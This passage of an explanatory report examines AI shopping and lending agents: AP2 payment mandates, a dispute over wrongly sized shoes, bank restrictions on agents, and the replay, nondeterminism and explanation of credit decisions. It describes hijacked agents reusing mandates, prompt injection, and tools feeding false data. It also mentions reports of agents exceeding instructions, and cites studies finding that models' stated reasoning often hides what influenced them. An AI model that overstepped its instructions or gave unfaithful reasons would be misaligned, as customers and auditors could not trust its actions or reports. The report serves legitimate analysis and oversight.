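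5. The credential provider, the company that supplies the card details, checks the payment mandates against the budget and issues a token for this purchase. It may involve the card network.
6. The merchant checks the basket against its own offer and against the customer's list, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the merchant signs one for the order.

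If the customer stays at her screen, she sees the finished basket and approves it herself, and there is no need for open mandates.

All the checks have to run in conventional code because AP2 treats every agent, including the customer's own, as a potential attacker. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions planted on a web page or in a message.

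A hijacked agent might try to use the same permission for several purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, but a hijacked agent is unlikely to obey. The companies that check mandates therefore need to record which ones they have already accepted. The specification also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. Its example mandate expires after an hour, which is long enough to buy shoes right away. A customer who wants the agent to wait for a sale may have to sign a mandate that lasts several weeks, which would give a hijacked agent just as long to misuse it.

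The signature on the customer's limits may not be her own. The protocol allows the company that runs the agent to sign on her behalf, and in the published example the key is labelled as the agent provider's. One company may also fill several or all of the roles, so the same firm could write the list of shoes, display it and sign it. Other firms can verify that it signed the list, but they must rely on its account of what the customer saw.

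### What the other schemes prove

Mastercard has developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, which relies on the companies' press release, describes it as a tamper-resistant log that links a customer's identity and instructions to the agent's action. Consumers, merchants and card issuers can consult the log in a dispute. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, as Google did with AP2, and plans to build it into its own service for agent payments.

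Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol solves a narrower problem. It signs the agent's identity, according to Eco, a vendor whose guide compares the schemes. This helps a shop admit genuine shopping agents and keep out other bots, but a genuine agent can still buy the wrong thing.

Machine-payment protocols were designed for software that buys from software, often in tiny amounts. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. An agent requests a data feed, and the server replies with the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request without any person approving the payment. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, adds signed receipts and can tie a payment to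 the exact content of a request, so that an attacker cannot reuse a valid payment for a different request.

| Scheme | What its record can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Somebody with the right key approved certain limits, and the purchase met them | Whether the limits matched what the customer asked for |
| Verifiable Intent | What the customer authorised, and what the agent then did | Whether she understood what she was authorising |
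| Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent made the request | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |
| x402 | A wallet paid for a request | Whether any person allowed the payment |
| MPP | The payment belonged to this exact request, if the server used that option | Whether any person allowed the payment |

A firm can use x402 and AP2 together. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample software in which x402 moves the money and an AP2 mandate provides the permission. For a data feed that costs a fraction of a cent, x402 alone is probably enough, since the owner can cap the loss by keeping little money in the wallet. An agent needs a mandate when it buys a person's shoes, pays their rent or moves their savings.

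### The wrong shoes

In this invented dispute, the customer wears a size 9, but the agent buys a size 8 for 95 dollars from a shop that doesn't accept returns. She asks for her money back.

The way the protocol expresses limits can lead customers to approve details they haven't seen. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of limit for the basket: a list of permitted merchants, and a list of permitted items with quantities. Each item has an identifier, usually the shop's stock code. The merchant's software can't check a limit such as "running shoes", so the agent first has to turn the phrase into codes. A shop with 40 suitable models in 12 sizes would have 480 codes (again invented figures), and a customer is unlikely to read them all before approving the mandate with a fingerprint. In the published example, the shoe's size is part of its code but is missing from the title in the customer's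 mandate, so a customer who looked only at the title would approve the shoe without seeing the size.

Suppose the agent took the shoe size from an old order, which was a present for the customer's sister. The agent listed only size 8 codes, the customer approved them, and every later check passed. The signatures show that the customer's limits allowed this pair, that the shop offered it at 95 dollars without returns, that the agent accepted the offer, and that nobody has altered the documents since. AP2 suggests that a card network could compare the signed mandate with the transaction details. Here the two would match perfectly, even though the shoes are the wrong size for the customer.

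The mandates do not contain her conversation with the agent. If she typed "size 9" and the agent ignored it, the proof is in the chat log of the company that runs the agent, and that company has an interest in the outcome. She never agreed to the ban on returns either. It appears in the merchant's signed basket, which she did not see, and the protocol has no ready-made limit that would have let her require a right of return. Developers can add one, but the merchant's software has to be able to check it.

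If the list had contained only size 9 codes, the merchant should have refused the order, and the documents would show that it had skipped its check. Whether the signatures help the customer therefore depends almost entirely on how well the agent translated her request before she approved it. The scheme moves the risk of a misunderstanding earlier and gives her one chance to catch it. The documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, says the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. It lists no document meant to protect the buyer.

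The merchant could have prevented the dispute, because the protocol lets it refuse to proceed on a vague request and bring the customer back to confirm the details. Doing so delays the purchase and may lose the sale, so merchants will probably ask more often if they bear the loss from wrong orders. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others and does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates. The bank may not have the checkout mandate at all, because the agent sends it to the merchant. The designers say an automatic way to fetch it would be very useful, but they have not specified one.

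### Who bears the loss

In the United States, the customer most likely does. Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and transfers from bank accounts. But under its official commentary, a customer who gives someone else access to her account and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments. The commentary was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, and it is not settled whether an agent, or the company behind it, counts as such a person. In any case, the size 8 shoes were within the signed limits, so she would struggle to call the payment unauthorised.

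With a credit card, US law limits her liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent with a signed mandate has at least apparent authority. She also cannot dispute the charge on the ground that the goods were not delivered as agreed, because the merchant delivered exactly what was in the basket. She can only rely on the merchant's goodwill or bring a claim against the company that runs the agent, whose terms may well exclude such claims.

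British payment law leads to a similar result under different rules. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the form she had agreed with her payment provider. If the bank's terms accept mandates, the payment for the shoes was authorised and the bank owes her nothing. If they do not, she can argue that she never properly consented. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment unless, broadly, she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent, and it may well argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent. The bank's log may not be enough to prove that she authorised the payment, so a signed mandate is useful to the bank too. The EU's second payment services directive has the same structure.

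Both laws also give customers a right to a refund of an authorised payment made through a merchant if they did not approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This right seems suited to open mandates, but it does not help the customer here, because the 95 she was charged is less than the 100 she allowed.

She gets her money back anyway, under the law of sales. In Britain and the EU, consumers who buy ordinary goods online can cancel within 14 days of delivery, and a shop cannot remove that right by calling its shoes non-refundable. She sends them back and loses at most the postage. The United States has no comparable general right for online purchases.

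The result would be worse in one of AP2's own examples, where a customer authorises an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for up to 1,000 dollars. The cancellation right does not cover tickets for a fixed date, so if the agent buys seats behind a pillar, a British customer has about as little protection as an American one. Consumer law therefore makes up for the weakness of payment law when an agent buys shoes, but not when it books the travel and events that people may be especially keen to delegate.

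The British Treasury's planned consultation on payments regulation, which Breeden mentioned in June, could settle whether a set of limits counts as consent and who pays when an agent misreads a request. Until new rules follow, each bank's terms determine whether limits count as consent, and the customer bears much of the risk of a misreading. It would be fairer for the company that runs the agent to bear that cost, at least where its own log shows that the customer asked for something else, because the company wrote the list of codes and can improve the software that writes them, while the customer can only read more carefully.

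### Valid signatures and a full audit trail

AP2's documentation describes its linked mandates as a complete audit trail. But Mao and colleagues, whose survey draws on 142 academic papers, protocol documents and industry reports, argue that an autonomous agent's audit trail has to cover the reasoning that led to a transaction as well as the transaction itself. An agent may process thousands of pieces of data before it makes one trade, and the path from those data to the trade is opaque. The researchers acknowledge that x402 leaves payment data and that MPP adds receipts and other records, but conclude that these traces fall short of full regulatory compliance.

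In the shoe example, the mandates contain the size 8 code but not the old order from which the agent took it. An investigator who has only the mandates cannot tell whether the agent misread the order, whether a web page misled it, or whether the customer asked for size 8.

The survey distinguishes two attacks that make the gap more serious. In one, a compromised tool changes a payment after the agent has made the right choice. Signatures work well against this, because the altered payment no longer matches the signed basket. In the other, a tool gives the agent false information, such as a wrong price, and the agent chooses badly. Signatures don't catch this, because every signature on the resulting payment is valid. They also don't reveal when a criminal has agents split a large sum into many small payments to stay below a reporting threshold, because each payment looks proper until someone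 adds them up.

The survey's conclusion about compliance is a judgement based on documents, not an audit. The survey concentrates on blockchain and software-to-software payments, and mostly leaves traditional payment systems for later work. Its description of AP2, with negotiation between agents and money held in escrow, does not match version 0.2. But anyone can check the central point by looking at what the protocols store. A payment protocol records an agreement between parties, and it would be odd to send every merchant the agent's full working notes. The company that runs the agent has to keep those notes, under an identifier that also appears in the mandates.

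### Why American banks are shutting agents out

While standards bodies work on mandates, many customers have given their agents a password. Several large American banks acted against this in October 2026. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that outside agents may not act in customers' accounts. The Paypers, citing the Financial Times and CNBC, reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits and that Citigroup does not let agents log in or make transactions on its digital platforms. JPMorgan and Citigroup still allow customers to share account data, such as balances, through approved services that can read the data but not move money.

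National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November instead permit agents at the customer's own risk and treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 contain a similar clause, presumably to cover agents that get past its block. These clauses may achieve less than they seem to, because the US law behind Regulation E does not let consumers waive its protection by contract. A clause adds little if the law already treats an agent's payment as authorised, and probably cannot make the payment authorised if the law does not.

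The banks give several reasons. Bank of America wants to establish who is liable for payments that an agent authorises, and believes that a person should approve money leaving an account. It also wants customers to be able to trace funds that an agent has moved. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that the bank is writing liability rules with agent developers. Dimon's reason was the danger of "rogue agents". Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that he said there could be thousands of them.

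The technical case is sound, because an agent with the customer's password has all her permissions and no limits of its own, and the bank's log shows only that she logged in. JPMorgan had already raised this attribution problem with the FSB. The evidence of actual harm is much weaker. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays reports by Reuters and Axios that some agents had tried to go beyond their instructions. But Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said it had seen no rogue ones, and there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. According to the National Law Review, the broker Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts to move money each week.

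Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has pointed out how much banks could lose to agents. American current accounts pay 0.1% on average, and an agent could automatically move idle cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about 47 billion dollars a year, close to half their combined earnings. That is an upper limit, since customers need some of the money for bills and many would never switch. But even a fifth of that cost would be more than 9 billion dollars a year, which gives the banks a strong motive to keep agents out.

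The timing fits either explanation, because the restrictions followed the September launch of Muse, a Meta assistant that made both password sharing and automatic savings transfers more likely. JPMorgan is also building its own service for sweeping customers' cash, so it evidently does not consider automated transfers too dangerous in themselves, although with its own software it at least knows who is acting. Better evidence will come from what banks permit once agents can identify themselves and carry signed limits. If a bank then lets an agent pay a shop but still refuses a transfer to the customer's own savings account elsewhere, it will struggle to justify the refusal on safety grounds, because the transfer is usually easier to reverse or trace.

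The restrictions apply to agents that log in to bank accounts. They do not stop the shoe purchase, because an agent under AP2 pays with a card token and needs no login. Agents' access to bank accounts depends largely on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer finance. Its 2024 rule would have required banks to share data with third parties that a customer has authorised, but a court blocked enforcement. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review. Open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. Because the rule mainly concerns data, even a version that includes AI agents would probably not require banks to let those agents move money.

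## Running a decision again and explaining it

The signed mandates in the shoe case could not show why the agent chose size 8. Borrowers who are refused credit also ask why, and the law entitles them to an answer. A lender can look for that answer in three ways. It can read the decision record to see what happened. It can replay the decision by running the same model on the stored inputs, which tests whether they lead to a refusal. It can also change one input and run the model again to see whether that input made a difference.

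### A refused loan on a scorecard

In this invented example, a woman applies for an $8,000 loan. The lender uses a scorecard, a simple credit model that adds up points for each fact about an applicant. The lender approves anyone with at least 200 points, and she gets 185.

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances at 82% of her limits | 30 | 50 | 60 |
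| Seven months in her job | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| One missed payment in two years | 60 | 52 | 70 |
| Oldest account opened nine years ago | 70 | 63 | 60 |
| Total | 185 | 205 | 255 |

An employee can find the four facts, the applicant's points and the cut-off in the record, and replay the decision by adding up four numbers. If the total came to 215, the lender would know it had stored the wrong inputs or the wrong version of the scorecard. The third level is just as easy. If the applicant's card balances had been at 45% of her limits, she would have earned 50 points for them instead of 30, bringing her total to 205, and she would have got the loan.

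Many lenders now use boosted trees instead. These models add up the results of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Nobody can follow that by hand, but a computer can rerun it in a fraction of a second and get the same score, apart perhaps from the last few digits if the software library has changed. Those digits matter only to an applicant whose score is almost exactly at the cut-off. The lender can also quickly rescore the application with thousands of different inputs, but explaining the score in words is harder.

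### The same loan with an agent

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with an agent. The agent reads three months of bank statements, looks up the employer in a company register, searches the lender's policies for "recent job change", refuses the loan and writes a paragraph of reasons. Reading this record takes longer than reading four numbers, but works the same way.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives the replies saved from the original run. If the applicant's employer has gone bankrupt since the refusal, a live rerun may produce a second refusal for a reason that did not exist at the time. Saved replies avoid this, but only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If it searches for "probation period" for the first time during the replay,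 the lender has no saved reply. Khatchadourian wants an explicit rule for such calls. The safest rule is probably to stop the replay there and record that the agent made a different call, because an invented reply would make it a replay of a different case. The lender also has to disconnect the replay from its live systems, or the applicant may receive a second refusal letter.

Changing one input is harder still, because an agent may answer differently even with the same inputs. Suppose it refuses this applicant in 90% of runs, however long she has been in her job. An investigator who runs it once with seven months in the job and once with 24 will see a refusal followed by an approval in 9% of such tests (0.9 × 0.1), and will wrongly conclude that the extra time made the difference. The lender needs perhaps 20 runs of each version to estimate how far the change shifts the probability of a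 refusal.

The number of runs also affects how consistent an agent looks. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent which gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 will give the same answer in all three of three runs 73% of the time, but in all eight of eight runs only 43% of the time. A supplier's report of perfect agreement over three runs is therefore weak evidence that its agent is consistent.

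### Why identical input can give a different answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally uses these probabilities to draw one at random. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. In theory, the same input should then always give the same text.

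Running a decision again often gives a different result, partly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers usually keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, so small rounding differences can still affect the result.

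A fixed order of addition would still give a fixed result. The order changes because a server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the software divides the additions among the graphics chip's cores differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four numbers to add. In a batch of one, the chip splits the work and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). In a batch of four, it adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. A popular explanation is that the order varies because the cores finish their work at unpredictable moments, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that this is mostly wrong. When the company's engineers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, they got the same result every time.

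The result for a loan applicant can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The number of other customers' requests processed in the same batch affects the rounding in her case, though their information does not enter it. A lender that rents the model over the internet usually cannot record the batch size.

The differences are tiny, and most change nothing. But when two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in shifting batches, with a fixed length of 512 tokens. In most cases, hundreds of tokens at the start were identical, but hardly any matched after the first difference. For a lender's agent, the first changed token could be part of a search term, which would lead the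 agent to read a different policy.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares number formats and numbers of chips. It concludes that spreading a model over more chips may make the rounding problem worse, and that a 32-bit format largely fixes it. That format needs twice the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

Providers also change their systems. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that a wrongly compiled sampling program had caused random anomalies in its model Claude at certain batch sizes. A provider could switch to a number format that costs less to run without telling anyone. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier research that detects such switches by comparing outputs, which works only if the outputs are otherwise stable.

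### What repeated runs have found

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight had "New York City". Both are correct, so checking facts would not have revealed the difference. When the engineers made the model add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

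Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM tested five models on financial tasks such as answering questions from company filings and writing database queries. They made 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. At temperature zero, two small models of 7 and 8 billion parameters produced the same text every time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 120 billion parameters, produced matching text in two of 16 runs.

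The researchers conclude that large models are inherently less repeatable and recommend small ones for regulated work. One of the two models in the recommended group is IBM's own. The measurements do not support the conclusion about size. Qwen3-235B is about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, yet it gave the same output 1,000 times once engineers had fixed the order in which numbers were added. The way IBM's service ran GPT-OSS-120B is therefore a more likely cause than the model's size. The study's perfect scores are also less certain than they look, because 16 identical runs are compatible with a true rate of about 81%.

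Identical text is also a stricter test than a lender needs, since two differently worded refusals have the same effect on the applicant. *Replayable Financial Agents*, a later paper by Khatchadourian, compares decisions and the steps behind them across 2,957 runs on invented cases. On 50 problems with faulty financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In three cases on suspicious transactions, GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of the IBM study's least consistent model, made the same tool calls in every run but reached different decisions.

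*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the exercise in July 2026 with newer models and more detailed records. Two models each handled 50 alerts about suspicious transactions and 50 data problems, with three runs per case. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for the case.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
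| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results of the tools | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, this share cannot fall below 33%, because every run matches itself, so 45% is close to no agreement. Even when all three runs reached the same decision, their steps differed in about two thirds of cases. The models ran at their providers' default settings, so some of the variation comes from ordinary sampling. The cases were invented, and Claude Sonnet 5 had one fewer complete case than the planned minimum.

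Some differences in the steps don't matter, such as whether an agent checks the sanctions list before or after the customer's profile. But in one case that Khatchadourian inspected, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and passed the problem to a person each time. Its search for earlier repairs found nothing in the first run, but in the other two a slightly different search phrase found an entry on 50 similar cases. An auditor who compared only the decisions and the names of the tools would have thought the runs were identical.

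The most repeatable agents in this work had little freedom. Two small models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, ran a reconciliation task in which every case required the same four tools. In 99 of 100 groups of eight runs, decisions, inputs and results all matched exactly, and the remaining group dropped out because of formatting errors. The models and cases differed from those in the table, so the fixed workflow may not fully explain the result. A lender should still try a fixed workflow first, since it adds no computing time.

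Agreement between runs cannot reveal a gap in the record. Khatchadourian took 48 runs that matched perfectly and deleted the first tool call from every record, then all the calls. The damaged records still matched each other perfectly. A check for required tools caught half of the deletions. The only check that caught them all compared each record with a separate list made by the software that carried out the calls. A lender should therefore keep such a list where the agent's logging software cannot alter it.

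### What repeatable answers cost

Batch-invariant computation adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, which rules out some of the shortcuts that make graphics chips fast. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with a small model on one chip, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

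On a shared server, one customer's request for repeatable answers can slow down everyone else's requests. Gond and colleagues measured a server that handled ten ordinary requests at a total of 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh had to be repeatable, the total fell to 415 because the whole batch had to use the slower, repeatable method. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74%.

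Both groups propose faster methods. The system by Gond and colleagues generates text the fast way, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests need no such correction, and the system skips the check for customers who do not want it. Zhao and colleagues instead pad each batch to a constant size with dummy entries during generation, and they process each new prompt separately. They report 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant methods. Each group tested its own system.

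For a lender, even the older methods seem affordable. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 applications a day and needs 30 seconds of chip time for each (invented figures), or about 17 hours in total. A slowdown like the one from 26 to 42 seconds would raise that to about 27 hours, so the lender would need two chips instead of one. However, a lender can only use these methods on a server it controls. If it rents the model, it depends on the provider to offer a repeatable mode.

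Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical text only if the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among chips all stay the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tests a correction for differences between number formats. The correction reduces those differences but does not eliminate them, and it adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches.

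Pinning the model version costs less. The lender requests a dated release instead of whatever the provider currently offers under that name, and stores every setting with the decision. It has to log the request its software actually sent. In Khatchadourian's older records, the log gave a temperature of zero for the Claude runs, but the software had left the setting out, so those runs used the provider's default. Anyone who relied on the log would have looked in the wrong place for the cause of the variation.

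Storing tool replies is also inexpensive, and it helps even if the model's text varies between runs. If a replay produces a different decision, a lender that has both the pinned version and the replies can at least rule out new facts as the cause.

### When the provider retires the model

US lenders must keep credit records for 25 months, so if a lender refuses a woman credit in January 2026, she can still find her record in early 2028. But the provider may have shut down the model by then, in which case the lender can read the record but can't run the decision again.

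The lender could instead run her case on the provider's newer model. If that model also refuses her, the matching result may be reassuring, but it doesn't explain the original refusal. If the newer model approves her, the old one was not necessarily wrong. The lender should not present either result as a replay of the original decision.

A lender that has notice of a model's shutdown can use the remaining weeks to rerun disputed cases and a sample of other refusals, test how changed inputs affect the results, and store everything it finds. It should also work out the reasons for each refusal when it makes the decision, rather than when somebody complains. If the model is withdrawn suddenly, the lender has no time for final tests and must also find another way to decide new applications.

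A lender that runs an open model itself can keep a copy of the weights indefinitely. To reproduce the same text, it also needs the old software and the same type of chip, which are harder to keep working as the equipment ages. A bank can keep one old server for disputes at modest expense. A contract for access to retired versions would be more practical for a small lender, if the provider agrees.

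### Deriving reasons from a model

Even a perfect replay reproduces the refusal without explaining it. Lenders have traditionally explained refusals with reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of employment", each linked to a factor in the scorecard. The software prints the phrases for the factors on which the applicant did worst. Which factors those are depends on what the applicant is compared with.

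Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the US rule, a lender can lawfully base its refusal letter on a comparison with applicants at or just above the cut-off, or with all applicants. Compared with the borderline group, the woman in the scorecard example lost 20 points on her card balances and 15 on her job. Compared with all applicants, she lost 30 points on her balances and 40 on her job. The main reason for her refusal therefore changes from her cards to her job, although the model and the facts are the same. The second comparison also adds her missed payment as a reason, because she did worse on it than the average applicant but better than the borderline group.

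Boosted trees have no points to compare, so lenders use feature attribution, which divides the difference between two scores among the inputs. Shapley values, a common method from game theory, average each input's effect over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reference applicant with low card balances and a long-held job has an estimated default risk of 5%. High balances alone raise it to 7%, a new job alone raises it to 6%, and both together raise it to 14%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%.

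If the balances come first, they add 2 percentage points (from 5 to 7), and if they come after the job, they add 8 (from 6 to 14). Their Shapley value is the average:

(2 + 8) / 2 = 5.

The job's two effects are 1 and 7 points, so its value is their average, 4. The values for the job and the balances add up to 9 points, the difference between 5% and 14%. These values depend on the reference applicant someone chose. If she had also started a job recently, her risk would be 6%, the balances would account for all of the remaining 8 points, and the job's value would be 0.

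A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different decision. With low balances the applicant's risk would be 6%, and with a long-held job it would be 7%, so either change alone would have got her the loan. If the lender instead refused anyone above 5.5%, neither change alone would be enough, but the attributions would still be 5 and 4 because they don't depend on the cut-off.

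Attributions and counterfactuals can therefore disagree without either being wrong. An attribution describes what raised the estimate, which helps an applicant who suspects an error in her data. A counterfactual is more useful if she wants to apply again. The suggested change needs checking, because software that searches for the smallest change may propose an impossible one, such as a longer career than her age allows. Making the change also doesn't guarantee approval, since the lender may have changed its model by the time she has paid off her cards.

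Neither method is easy to apply to an agent. An exact Shapley calculation for 12 inputs needs results for 4,096 combinations (2 to the power of 12). At 20 runs per combination, explaining one refused loan would take 81,920 runs, though approximations need far fewer. An agent also chooses some of its inputs by deciding what to look up, so there may be no fixed list of 12.

### Whether an agent's written reasons are evidence

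An agent's output often includes reasons in fluent English. Axelsen and colleagues, for example, count the rationales in their Danish prototype's logs as explainability. Whether an agent's stated reasons describe what produced the decision is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A credit agent could similarly be influenced by an applicant's name or address but write an explanation that mentions only her job.

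Planted hints are artificial, and models may do better on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints. It used pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for models that consistently gave contradictory answers with plausible arguments for both. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus looks very unfaithful in the test with planted hints and almost perfectly faithful in this one. Both studies also used models that are now old. A lender therefore cannot apply either figure to its own agent and has to test the agent on its own cases.

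Khatchadourian's July 2026 test gives a more direct reason for caution. In the case with the two search phrases, Claude Sonnet 5 also gave a different written reason for involving a person in each of the three runs. The differences may be mostly wording, but the first run found no earlier repairs and the other two did, so the runs relied on different evidence. The explanation in the lender's file is therefore one of several that the same case could have produced.

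In the runs behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, a small program extracted each decision from the model's text. When it found none, it entered a default such as "investigate", and the records do not show which decisions were defaults. If a lender's default were "refuse", a later explanation could give convincing reasons for a refusal that the model never made.

Written reasons are still useful, because a lender can check them. Khatchadourian proposes measuring the share of factual claims in an output that the stored evidence supports. If an agent makes four claims about the applicant and the bank statements confirm three, the share is 75%. He has not yet validated a program to do this, and the check would be easy to get wrong, because a claim that an account exceeded its limit can contain the right account and amounts even though the balance was below the limit.

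A reason the agent gives can also be true without having influenced the decision. If the agent cites the applicant's seven months in the job as a reason for refusal, the lender can change the figure to 24 and run the case 20 times with each. If refusals fall from 18 to 4, time in the job clearly mattered, but if they fall only to 17, the lender should not cite it in the letter. Written reasons are therefore useful for choosing which inputs to test, but on their own they are weak evidence of why the agent acted.

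### What the law asks for

Regulation B, which implements the law against credit discrimination, requires American lenders to explain refusals. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that denies an application has 30 days to send a notice with the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender cannot simply write that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

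Under the official interpretation, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help her. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if she would not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

Where a lender does not use a scoring system, its reasons for refusing a loan must come from what the person making the decision actually reviewed. An agent that refuses a loan by itself fits neither case well, because it has no fixed factors to score and no person reviewed anything. The lender is still responsible for the accuracy of its refusal letter, so copying the agent's written explanation into it without testing it would be risky.

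In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders using complex models not to pick reasons from the standard form unless those reasons accurately reflected what the model had used. Guda and colleagues report that the CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B left the underlying requirement unchanged.

The leading case in the European Union concerns a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the reason was a negative result from an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the check worked. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the company had not provided it. The court that had to enforce this finding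 asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to tell her in practice.

The Court answered that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complicated formula is not enough, because few customers could understand it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

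A lender using a scorecard can satisfy both laws fairly easily. With an agent, it is harder to show what was "actually applied". A general description of how the agent assesses applications does not show what it did in her case, and a replay may not either, because it may have followed different steps. The lender needs the record of the original run to establish the procedure, and repeated tests with changed inputs to find out which facts mattered. Neither law requires the lender to reproduce the same text, so one with a limited budget should spend it on complete records and these tests before paying for batch-invariant computation.

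The FSB's June draft advises firms to adopt more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or to consider compensating controls. A lender can use a simpler design in which the agent collects the facts from bank statements and registers but leaves the decision to a scorecard or boosted trees. The lender can then replay the decision exactly and derive the reasons from a fixed list of inputs. The agent may still misread a document, but an applicant who has been in her job for seven years will notice if the letter gives "seven months in current employment" as the reason.

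## Testing an autonomous engine for unfair treatment

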